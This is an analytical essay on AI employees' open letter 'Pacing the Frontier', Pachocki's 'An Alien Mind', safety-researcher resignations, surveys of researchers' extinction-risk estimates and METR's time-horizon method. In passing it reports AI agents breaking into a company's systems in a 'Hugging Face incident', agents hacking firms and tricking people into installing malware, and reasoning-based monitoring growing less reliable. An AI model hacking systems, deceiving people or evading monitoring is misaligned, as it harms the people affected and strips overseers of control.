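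The letter does not ask for a pause. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story carried by ABC11, wrongly reported that the signatories had urged the US government to slow AI development. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them. He told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to slow down later, with a third party to support them.

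The Decoder pointed out that the signatories disagree, and their personal comments show this. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Micah Carroll thought people might soon urgently want an international slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Vie McCoy, also at OpenAI, opposes stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

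The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected many of these comments in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thinks the letter's wording made such a list possible because people could sign it without agreeing on when to act or exactly what they feared.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years, thought the letter's wording much too soft. The letter opens by saying that AI could create a far better future but that this "is not guaranteed". Soares replied that experts are arguing over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. He also thought the public would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of a test environment, while many signatories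 had in mind machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is deliberately ambiguous, and defends this as necessary to get so many people to sign.

### Who signed it

A copy of the list from 28 July has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The list had grown to 1,171 by the next day and 1,324 by 2 August, when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it, and later reached 1,386. The signatories include Dario Amodei and several of his Anthropic co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI division and the start-up Thinking Machines. Mowshowitz pointed out that SpaceX, which owns Musk's xAI, was missing.

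Andrew Trask, a computer scientist, estimated what share of each company's staff had signed the letter by the evening of 28 July. He got 9.8% for Anthropic (546 of 5,567), 3.3% for OpenAI (350 of 10,473) and 1.9% for Google and its DeepMind laboratory (199 of 10,219), or about 4% overall. He used a very rough method, searching the letter's web page for each company's name and dividing the count by the number of employees on LinkedIn, where people write their own profiles and do not always update them when they leave a job.

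The Google figure is the least reliable. Google employs well over 100,000 people, so Trask's total of 10,219 can cover only part of the company. The signatories may not all come from that part, since most gave their employer simply as Google and one is a security officer in its cloud business. For all the companies, the counts of signatories and staff include recruiters and salespeople as well as researchers. The figures support the conclusion that Anthropic's employees were the most willing to sign, but they do not show what share of any company's researchers signed.

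Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Anthropic said its research on AI systems that help build their successors pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI expected that "at some point in the future" progress might be so fast that the world would have to pace it. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

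Meta was more divided. Its chief AI scientist signed the same day Mark Zuckerberg complained that the talk at rival laboratories was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", as The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

### Why companies say they cannot slow down alone

Axios compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two companies would each score 3 if both went slowly and 1 if both raced. If only one raced, it would score 4 and the other 0. Whatever its rival does, each company scores one more point by racing, so both race and end up with 1 instead of 3.

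The companies say that if one of them slowed down, it would lose customers and investors, and less cautious rivals would take over the frontier. American companies and officials also fear that China would catch up, since Chinese developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind. Competitors also cannot simply agree to slow down. Geoff Penington, a signatory at OpenAI, mentioned antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competing firms. A government could change the law or act as a referee. Experts told Nolan that the companies want a neutral body that can verify a slowdown and apply the same rules to everyone at the same time.

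However, the payoffs change if the companies believe their own warnings. A company that races alone may win the market, but it also risks a disaster that would hurt its own managers and their families. Suppose this risk cuts the reward for racing alone from 4 to 2. Each company would now rather go slowly if it knew its rival was doing the same, but it would still race if its rival raced. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Reliable proof that the others have slowed down may be enough to keep each company from racing, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma somebody has to punish cheats, because a player gains by cheating even when everyone else is honest. Companies that sincerely expect a catastrophe should therefore be easier to coordinate than ordinary competitors, provided that inspectors can see what they are doing.

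Companies can evidently delay briefly on their own, so the claim that nobody can slow down alone is also too strong. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, and Anthropic has since promised to wait 14 days before building on a new model. Companies have not shown that they could sustain long delays, and a great deal of money is at stake. Axios puts the share of the US stock market tied to expectations about AI at roughly 40%.

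### Jakub Pachocki's "An Alien Mind"

The most detailed warning from inside a company is *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 6 September 2026. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist and helps decide what the company builds. He recalls a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him that OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in words before they answer. He and a colleague stayed at the office trying to take in that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetime.

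Based on internal results, he now has "a strong expectation" that progress can continue at its present speed until AI systems largely drive their own development. He expects the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as those of the past three years. He thinks the main cause of progress is computing power, and that new algorithms are mostly discoveries researchers make along the way. He also thinks AI will become very useful or very dangerous well before it matches people at everything, because it only needs to surpass them in enough respects.

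For Pachocki, the central problem is generalisation, or how a model behaves in situations unlike those in its training. He distinguishes *goal alignment*, where the model tries to do the task it is given, from *value alignment*, where it holds to good principles even when its instructions are unclear or its situation is new. He finds weaknesses in both of the main ways developers train for alignment.

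One method is to reward the model for behaviour that fits a written set of principles. This works well on average but can fail in cases the training did not cover. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident followed a rule against manipulating people but still broke into the company's systems. The other method is to train the model on examples of good conduct, or to strengthen the well-behaved part of what it has learned. A model trained this way may think in an aligned way at first, but it can learn to bend its good principles if developers then train it hard on very difficult goals.

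Nobody has a satisfactory theory of when good behaviour will generalise, so developers have to monitor their models to find out. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's most important monitoring method, reading the model's written reasoning, is becoming less reliable. He says GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but he is not confident that improvements in alignment will outpace those in general intelligence by enough. For these reasons, he believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

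He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. He wants these standards to be mandatory for continued development and enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. He asks governments to make international coordination on AI a top priority. At the same time, he wants researchers to direct automated AI research towards alignment and accepts that developers need better models to build defences against dangerous ones.

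Outsiders cannot check the internal results behind Pachocki's forecast, and he does not say how long "much longer" is or how much alignment would be enough. But his conclusion holds even if the forecast is somewhat wrong, because whether a more capable model arrives in one year or four, developers have reason for caution if they cannot tell how it will behave.

Pachocki is helping to bring about what he warns against. OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he thinks this is the only way to stay at the frontier, although he does not think greatly accelerating the research is right for the field as a whole. These positions are consistent if OpenAI is safer than whoever would replace it, but every company in the race can make that claim about itself, and they cannot all be right.

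### Two resignations and an estimate

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned two days after Pachocki published his essay. He had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. He wrote on X that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to the Associated Press report by Huamani (2026), *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. He added that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had over 150 million views within two days.

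Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was worried about what would happen later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He also thought that fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped people justify pressing on. In *Fortune*, Forlini (2026) objected that he had not said what anyone should do about the danger. The criticism of the post is fair, though people can be right about a danger without knowing a remedy.

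The replies from Anthropic's staff surprised many readers more than the resignation did. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote that Coxon was correct. He personally put the probability that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His colleague Samuel Marks said that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that more senior employees are generally more worried. Axios summarised these statements in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) as a warning about "this decade". But Coxon meant the decade ending in about 2030, while Hubinger meant the ten years to 2036, which is a large difference if progress is as fast as they say.

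Hubinger did not explain how he arrived at 10%, which is his own judgment rather than a calculation or Anthropic's position. Still, he is responsible for much of the company's work on the problem, and he thinks the danger is far from negligible. People do not normally accept a 10% chance of death for a better product, and he believes everyone faces that chance.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI product launches, resigned at the beginning of October after three and a half years at the company. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care, as The News International reported in *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response,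 a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures get bigger as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

Robinson wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, laborious planning, as Сизов (2026) reported in *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»*. The airport comparison partly supports the other side, because aviation also became safe largely by trial and error, as investigators studied crashes and the industry changed its practices. That worked because each crash, however terrible, left the rest of the world intact. Robinson's argument is strong if an AI failure might be irreversible,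 but much weaker if every failure will be like the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. This may be true, but a company that relies on trial and error would also keep strengthening its practices, so the reply does not address Robinson's criticism.

### Do insiders gain from warning?

Critics say that AI companies talk about how dangerously powerful their products are to raise their valuations, and that they invite regulation because established companies can cope with it better than newcomers. The critics have some reason for suspicion, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public when these warnings appeared.

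The publicity explanation doesn't fit the individuals' behaviour very well. Axios reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had accused OpenAI as well. Hubinger said publicly that his employer had no plan for its most important technical problem, and Pachocki wrote that no laboratory, including his own, could responsibly continue at full speed for much longer. Both would be strange claims to make in order to attract investors. Coxon also claims that executives sound calmer in the press than in private, and Axios reporters say that the dozens of insiders they had talked to over several months seemed increasingly frightened.

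The charge about regulation is harder to dismiss, because compulsory audits would burden a small company more than OpenAI, and a slowdown that applied to everyone would preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead when it began. A few days before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others had published a letter in favour of open-weight models. Willison noted that Anthropic did not sign it. Amodei said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and instead called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of another developer's model. A crackdown might reduce the risk of misuse, but it would also protect Anthropic's business. The companies that signed the letter have interests too. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips if more people can build AI.

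*Pacing the Frontier* doesn't propose a specific rule, so it does not yet favour anyone. If its signatories later ask for specific measures, outsiders can judge who would gain from them. It would count in the companies' favour if they supported rules that restrict the leading companies most, such as limits on how they use their own unreleased models.

Sincere people can also be wrong. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who reacted angrily to the statements by Anthropic's staff, recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was wrongly certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement.

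### Religious and political leaders

Pope Leo XIV, who has no commercial interest in AI, told the cardinals two days after his election in May 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution, and that AI now posed new challenges to "human dignity, justice and labour". He returned to AI in an address in December 2025 and in an encyclical the following year. The concern he described to the cardinals does not depend on superintelligence or on when it might arrive. He can speak with authority to many millions of people about the value of work and human dignity.

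The political scientist Francis Fukuyama has called for a treaty. If the companies are right that no country will slow down alone, some agreement between governments will be necessary, and political scientists know more than AI researchers about why governments keep or break such agreements.

Legislators can act on a smaller scale without waiting for one. On 3 September 2026, the sponsors of three American state laws on frontier AI published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* on the New York State Assembly's website. They said that the race to build more powerful systems had made public protection more urgent, and called recent reports of AI agents hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software "a warning shot to us all". Their argument relies less on predictions than Coxon's does, because it is based on events that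 had already happened. The sponsors also had an interest in citing these incidents, which strengthened the case for their own laws.

An opinion article in Deseret News (2026) complained that none of the calls to slow AI before *Pacing the Frontier* had made "the slightest difference". This is nearly true of the 2023 pause letter. By the autumn of 2026, company leaders were doing more. Amodei published a plan for more careful development four days after Coxon resigned, and at the end of September the heads of the leading companies signed a non-binding safety pledge with President Trump. Nobody can say how much of this was due to letters and how much to that summer's hacking incidents.

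### What a list of signatures can and cannot tell us

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it helps to establish "common knowledge", meaning that people know about the concern and know that everybody else knows too. Before the letter, an engineer at Google might have suspected that colleagues and rivals shared her worries but been afraid to raise them. Afterwards she could point to more than a thousand names, and no manager could say that only a few eccentrics felt that way. Establishing this common knowledge is an achievement whether or not the signatories' fears are accurate.

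The list is much less useful as evidence about the future. The signatories work in the same few buildings, read the same posts and see the same demonstrations, so their 1,300 signatures are much weaker evidence than 1,300 independent judgments would be. A signature also doesn't show how strongly the signer feels. Gao, who thinks survival depends on slowing down, counts the same as Ball, who doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be needed.

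About 96% of the employees in Trask's estimate had not signed by the first evening, and their silence is just as hard to interpret. Some must have disagreed, while others may not have heard of the letter or may have worried about their jobs. In a 2024 open letter reported by The Hill, current and former employees of AI companies complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns and that some of them feared retaliation. Almost a quarter of the first signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* withheld their names, even though two of the largest employers endorsed it.

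Senior people are prominent on the list. This seems to support Marks's remark that they worry most, unless the organisers concentrated on senior staff, as Mowshowitz thinks they did. In that case, the list would look the same whatever junior employees believed. Finding out what AI researchers typically think would require surveying a sample of them, including those who would never sign a letter.

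## What surveys of AI researchers find

A survey can reach researchers who would never sign an open letter, but it is a good guide to what researchers typically think only if enough of them respond.

### The 2023 survey and its question on speed

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran the best-known survey to ask AI researchers directly about the speed of AI progress, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They tried to contact everyone who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. Their emails reached about 18,500 people, and 2,778 (15%) replied. Publishing at one of these conferences shows that someone does serious AI research, but it doesn't show that they have worked on a frontier model.

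In one survey, AI researchers were asked, "What rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make you ..." They were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. Of the respondents, 38.4% chose faster progress (15.6% much faster, 22.8% somewhat faster), 34.7% chose slower progress (29.9% somewhat slower, 4.8% much slower), and 26.9% chose the current speed.

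Almost 80% of the researchers surveyed wanted AI progress to continue at its current speed or change only modestly. Among those who wanted a drastic change, more than three times as many chose much faster progress as much slower. The survey took place seven months after the open letter that called for a pause.

The instruction to assume that any change in pace would apply to all projects matters because companies say they can't slow down alone. Respondents could choose slower progress without worrying that a rival company or country would get ahead, yet only about a third did. However, the question was about what would make them hopeful, not about policy, so someone who chose slower progress might still oppose any law that would bring it about.

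"Current speed" meant the speed of AI progress in 2023. If AI has advanced faster since then, some of the 26.9% who chose that answer would now have to choose "slower" to get the pace they wanted at the time. Combined with those who chose slower progress, 61.6% wanted AI to advance no faster than it did in 2023.

Most respondents also said that their own area of AI had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it than in the first. This supports the claim that progress has sped up, but only over a short period, since the median respondent had worked in the area for five years.

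### How likely researchers thought a catastrophe was

Grace and colleagues asked about catastrophe in several ways. Nearly all respondents answered a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each also received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

| Outcome | Respondents | Median probability | Mean probability |
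|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence has "extremely bad" long-run effects, such as human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or a similar loss of power | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

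Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave the bad outcome a probability of at least 10%.

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Suppose five researchers put the chance at 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean is 16.2%, and about three quarters of it comes from the 60% answer. If that answer were 90%, the mean would rise to 22.2% but the median would stay at 5%.

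The median better reflects what a typical researcher believes. But someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, with no reason to trust one respondent over another, might sensibly use the mean, because the pessimistic minority could be right.

All three extinction questions include outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, so neither number is an estimate of extinction alone. The press reported the result as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Katja Grace leads the survey. In the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, her research group in Berkeley, California, she admits that it is unclear how much of the 5% is literal extinction.

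Respondents gave all these answers seven months after the release of GPT-4, before the advances of 2025 and 2026. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 she described the results as "coming soon". In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

### Müller and Bostrom's earlier poll

Some AI researchers expressed concern in surveys decades before ChatGPT. In the early 1970s, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists and asked some of them about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those asked called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

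In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the Oxford philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom recall Michie's poll and report their own from 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people and received 170 replies. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. On average, respondents gave an 18% chance that the long-run effect of such machines on humanity would be "extremely bad", explained in the questionnaire as an existential catastrophe, and a further 13% chance that it would be bad on balance.

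The drop from 18% to the 9% mean for "extremely bad" in 2023 is weak evidence that researchers had become much less worried, because Müller and Bostrom combined four very different groups. The mean was 24% among participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence and 18% among participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI. These two groups supplied about two thirds of the replies, and Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences. The mean was only 8% among the 29 of the 100 most cited AI researchers who replied, and 6% among members of the Greek AI association.

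The most cited researchers are the group most like the conference authors surveyed in 2023, and their 8% is almost the same as the later 9%. This is weak evidence because the group had only 29 people, but it suggests that technical researchers' opinions stayed about the same during a decade when the technology changed enormously.

The poll also shows that surveys can miss people who reject their questions. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and called it a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. They found no sign that non-respondents expected advanced AI later than respondents did, but three answers are too few to be sure.

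### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, surveys the same people repeatedly so that a change in the sample isn't mistaken for a change of opinion. Its panel includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the AI industry, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys in which panellists give numerical forecasts. The institute plans to continue them for three years, according to its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

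The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts, collected in spring 2026, of when artificial general intelligence will exist. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. To qualify, a commercially available system would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, and cost no more than five times as much as the human.

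Both dates are conditional on such a system arriving before 2100, which the median panellist in each group gave an 80% chance. The experts' forecast therefore amounts to roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%). On the same condition, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without the condition, those chances fall to about 20% and 60%, so the date with an even chance is somewhere between 2050 and 2065. A 20% chance by 2039 is still a good reason for governments to prepare.

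In 2023, Grace and colleagues combined their respondents' forecasts into a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. That target was harder than the panel's, because it included physical work and required machines to be cheaper than people. Yet the panel's experts gave a later date, even after more than two years of rapid progress. Comparing dates from different surveys can therefore mislead.

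Comparing the same people over time is a safer way to measure changes in opinion. Panellists estimated AI's importance in 2040 on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' mean estimate rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Still, about three quarters of the participants moved by no more than one level, and 11% lowered their estimate by more than one level.

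### The disputed scenario question

In its first survey, the institute described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030, resulting from slow, moderate or rapid progress. It asked what percentage of the panel would then choose each as the best match. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario, in which AI outcompetes any software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer, a 23% chance.

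Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel predicted a share of votes, not a probability. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compared this with an election. A forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote does not mean that he has a 55% chance of becoming president.

The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far apart the numbers could be. In a simplified version of the example, a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it by mistake if it does not. The average share she should expect is

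0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

This is her best answer because the institute scores forecasts by their squared error. If it scored them by absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case. Neither answer matches the 23% she believes. Most panellists probably didn't do this calculation, and one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, so nobody knows exactly what the published average measures.

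The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the design, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts against them. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. Titotal accepted both points and noted that this was only one question of 18, but wanted the institute to ask for the probability directly as well, which would have taken little extra effort.

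Bouchard separately objected that even the slow scenario was so ambitious that it might have pushed all the answers towards rapid progress. AI's performance in programming and mathematics during 2026 has made the slow scenario look modest in those fields, so the objection now applies mainly to the scenario's household robots.

The 2026 question about artificial general intelligence has some of the same difficulty. The institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The answer is at least a probability, but a panellist who thinks her colleagues will be slow to admit that the system exists would give a later date than she expects it to arrive.

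### Who answers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at frontier laboratories. The laboratory staff may have learned something from unreleased models, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to apply for jobs there. Interviews cannot separate these two effects.

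A survey at a public lecture at Harvard in March 2026 shows how much self-selection can affect results. Nate Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the views of 89 audience members before and after the lecture. Before it, their median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment was about 50%, and the mean was 50.5%. AI researchers had answered an almost identical question with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. After the lecture, the audience's median was about 70%.

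Some of the gap has other causes. Kestin and Soares told the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, offered ranges instead of asking for a number, and asked more than two years later. But people who attended a lecture with that title were also evidently more concerned about the risk than most, even at Harvard. Before the talk, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024, when pollsters used the same wording.

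A milder version of this could affect any survey that most recipients don't answer. If a fifth of all researchers put the risk at 50% and the rest put it at 5%, the true mean is 14%. But if the worried fifth are twice as likely to reply, they will make up a third of the respondents and the survey's mean will be 20%, though its median will still be 5%.

Grace makes a good case that this did not produce her median. Her invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and she offered respondents $50 so that people without strong views would also take part. About 95% of people who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. Most importantly, the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to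 have replied out of interest in the subject.

Her evidence is less reassuring about the mean, which a few very worried people can raise. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a higher median risk, 9%. They may have understood the danger better, or they may have thought about it because they were already worried. Some of the bias also lowers the estimated risk, because researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply but gave a higher median, 10%.

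### How wording changes the answers

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave an even chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116, nearly seven decades later. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should have been close together.

The difference may be reasonable, since respondents asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs, which may have reminded them of difficulties they would otherwise have overlooked. But if a few preliminary questions can move the date by decades, researchers probably don't have a settled date in mind. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations and showing the range of opinion more clearly, which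 is more honest than quoting 2047 alone.

The form of the question also had a large effect. Some respondents gave the year in which they thought machines would have an even chance of doing every task, and their answers put that year 17 years away. Others gave the probability that machines would be able to do so within 10, 20 or 40 years, and their answers implied an even chance in 34 years.

The median probability given for human extinction from AI advances in general was 5%, but the median for extinction caused by people's inability to control AI was 10%. The second event is a case of the first, so it cannot be more probable. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. The most likely explanation is that mentioning a particular way things could go wrong made extinction easier to imagine.

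In another study, the Forecasting Research Institute found that how the question was asked had a far larger effect among members of the public. People who gave the risk of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5%. When people were asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and given examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

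If AI researchers were equally suggestible, their 5% would mean almost nothing. Grace doubts that they are, because someone who believed the risk was one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, and many respondents gave 10% or more. This is a fair reply, but only an experiment on AI researchers could show how much their answers would fall. Until then, the figures are better evidence that researchers take the risk seriously than that their estimates are accurate.

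### Whether building AI helps people forecast it

Critics used to cite a 2012 study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, which found that experts' predictions about AI were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The correction removes one argument against the experts but doesn't show that they forecast well.

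Researchers know which methods are improving and which problems remain unsolved despite repeated attempts, which should help them predict what AI will be able to do in the next few years. A forecast of extinction also depends on what companies and governments do, and like the prize-winners, researchers get little help from their work in predicting that. Grace and colleagues make a similar point, and add that specialists in other fields have often forecast badly.

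Survey respondents also disagreed so widely that many of their forecasts must be far from the truth. The average forecast can still be accurate if individual errors cancel out, as they often do when a crowd guesses an animal's weight. The errors won't cancel out if people who have read the same papers all err in the same direction.

The best test would be a long record of forecasts whose target dates have passed, but Sarma and colleagues say the field does not have one. The institute's panel is starting to build one. Before its survey closed in May, an Anthropic model had almost reached the panel's prediction for the end of 2026 on one software benchmark. This early result suggests caution about the slower forecasts.

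Surveys of thousands of AI researchers show that some of them worry about AI destroying humanity, contrary to the old claim that nobody who works on AI does. This finding is more modest than a forecast, and it doesn't depend on the researchers having any forecasting skill.

### Worry without agreement about speed

Many AI researchers worry about catastrophe but don't want AI progress to slow down. In a 2023 survey, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, while 34.7% preferred slower progress. Even if everyone who preferred slower progress was in the first group, about 23% of respondents must have given such an outcome at least a 5% chance and still preferred the current pace or a faster one.

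These answers may be consistent. Among respondents, 68.3% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and somebody who expects AI to cure diseases may think delay would do too much harm. Others may doubt that anyone would use the extra time well. About 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, roughly twice the share who wanted slower progress, so many apparently wanted faster safety work without a slowdown in the rest of AI. More than half also thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of the research, but researchers can take a risk seriously and still find the public discussion of it ill-informed.

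Extinction is also not the main worry for most AI researchers. For the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers "What worries you most about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. The results differ greatly from those of surveys that ask for probabilities. According to Grace, only 4% of the people the team contacted took part, so the sample may be less representative than hers.

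A person can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about something that is already happening. In the 2023 survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of worsening inequality. Slower progress might give people more time to adapt to these problems, but stopping the development of more capable models would not remove them, since existing models can already produce convincing falsehoods.

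Newer surveys show more support for restraint, though none repeats the 2023 question. In one that Tech Brew (2025) reported, four in ten researchers said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% said it should. Researchers content with the current pace could also hold the first view. Sandle (November 2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

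That could mean the advances and incidents of 2026 have changed researchers' minds. It could also reflect the narrower subject, because a researcher may want the most powerful models to advance more slowly but still want faster progress in medical imaging or weather forecasting. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported a similar middle position among Americans, who wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

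Someone would have to ask a comparable sample the 2023 question again to find out whether researchers have changed their views. Until then, the surveys support the claim that concern about catastrophe is widespread among AI researchers, but not that they agree slower progress would be better.

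## How fast AI has improved, and whether forecasters expected it

Surveys record what researchers think about the speed of AI progress. Measurements of what models can do show how fast it has been, and forecasts whose dates have passed show whether experts expected it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that tests what frontier models can do. Its time-horizon chart is so familiar in the industry that people often just call it "the METR graph", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

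METR's researchers start with tasks that have a clear result, mostly in software, such as making a slow program run faster. They pay people with the relevant expertise to do the tasks, and use the average time of successful attempts as each task's length. They then run AI models on the same tasks and record how often each model succeeds.

Models usually succeed at tasks that take a person a minute and usually fail at tasks that take a person weeks. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results for each model:

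p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes people time t, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so the time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

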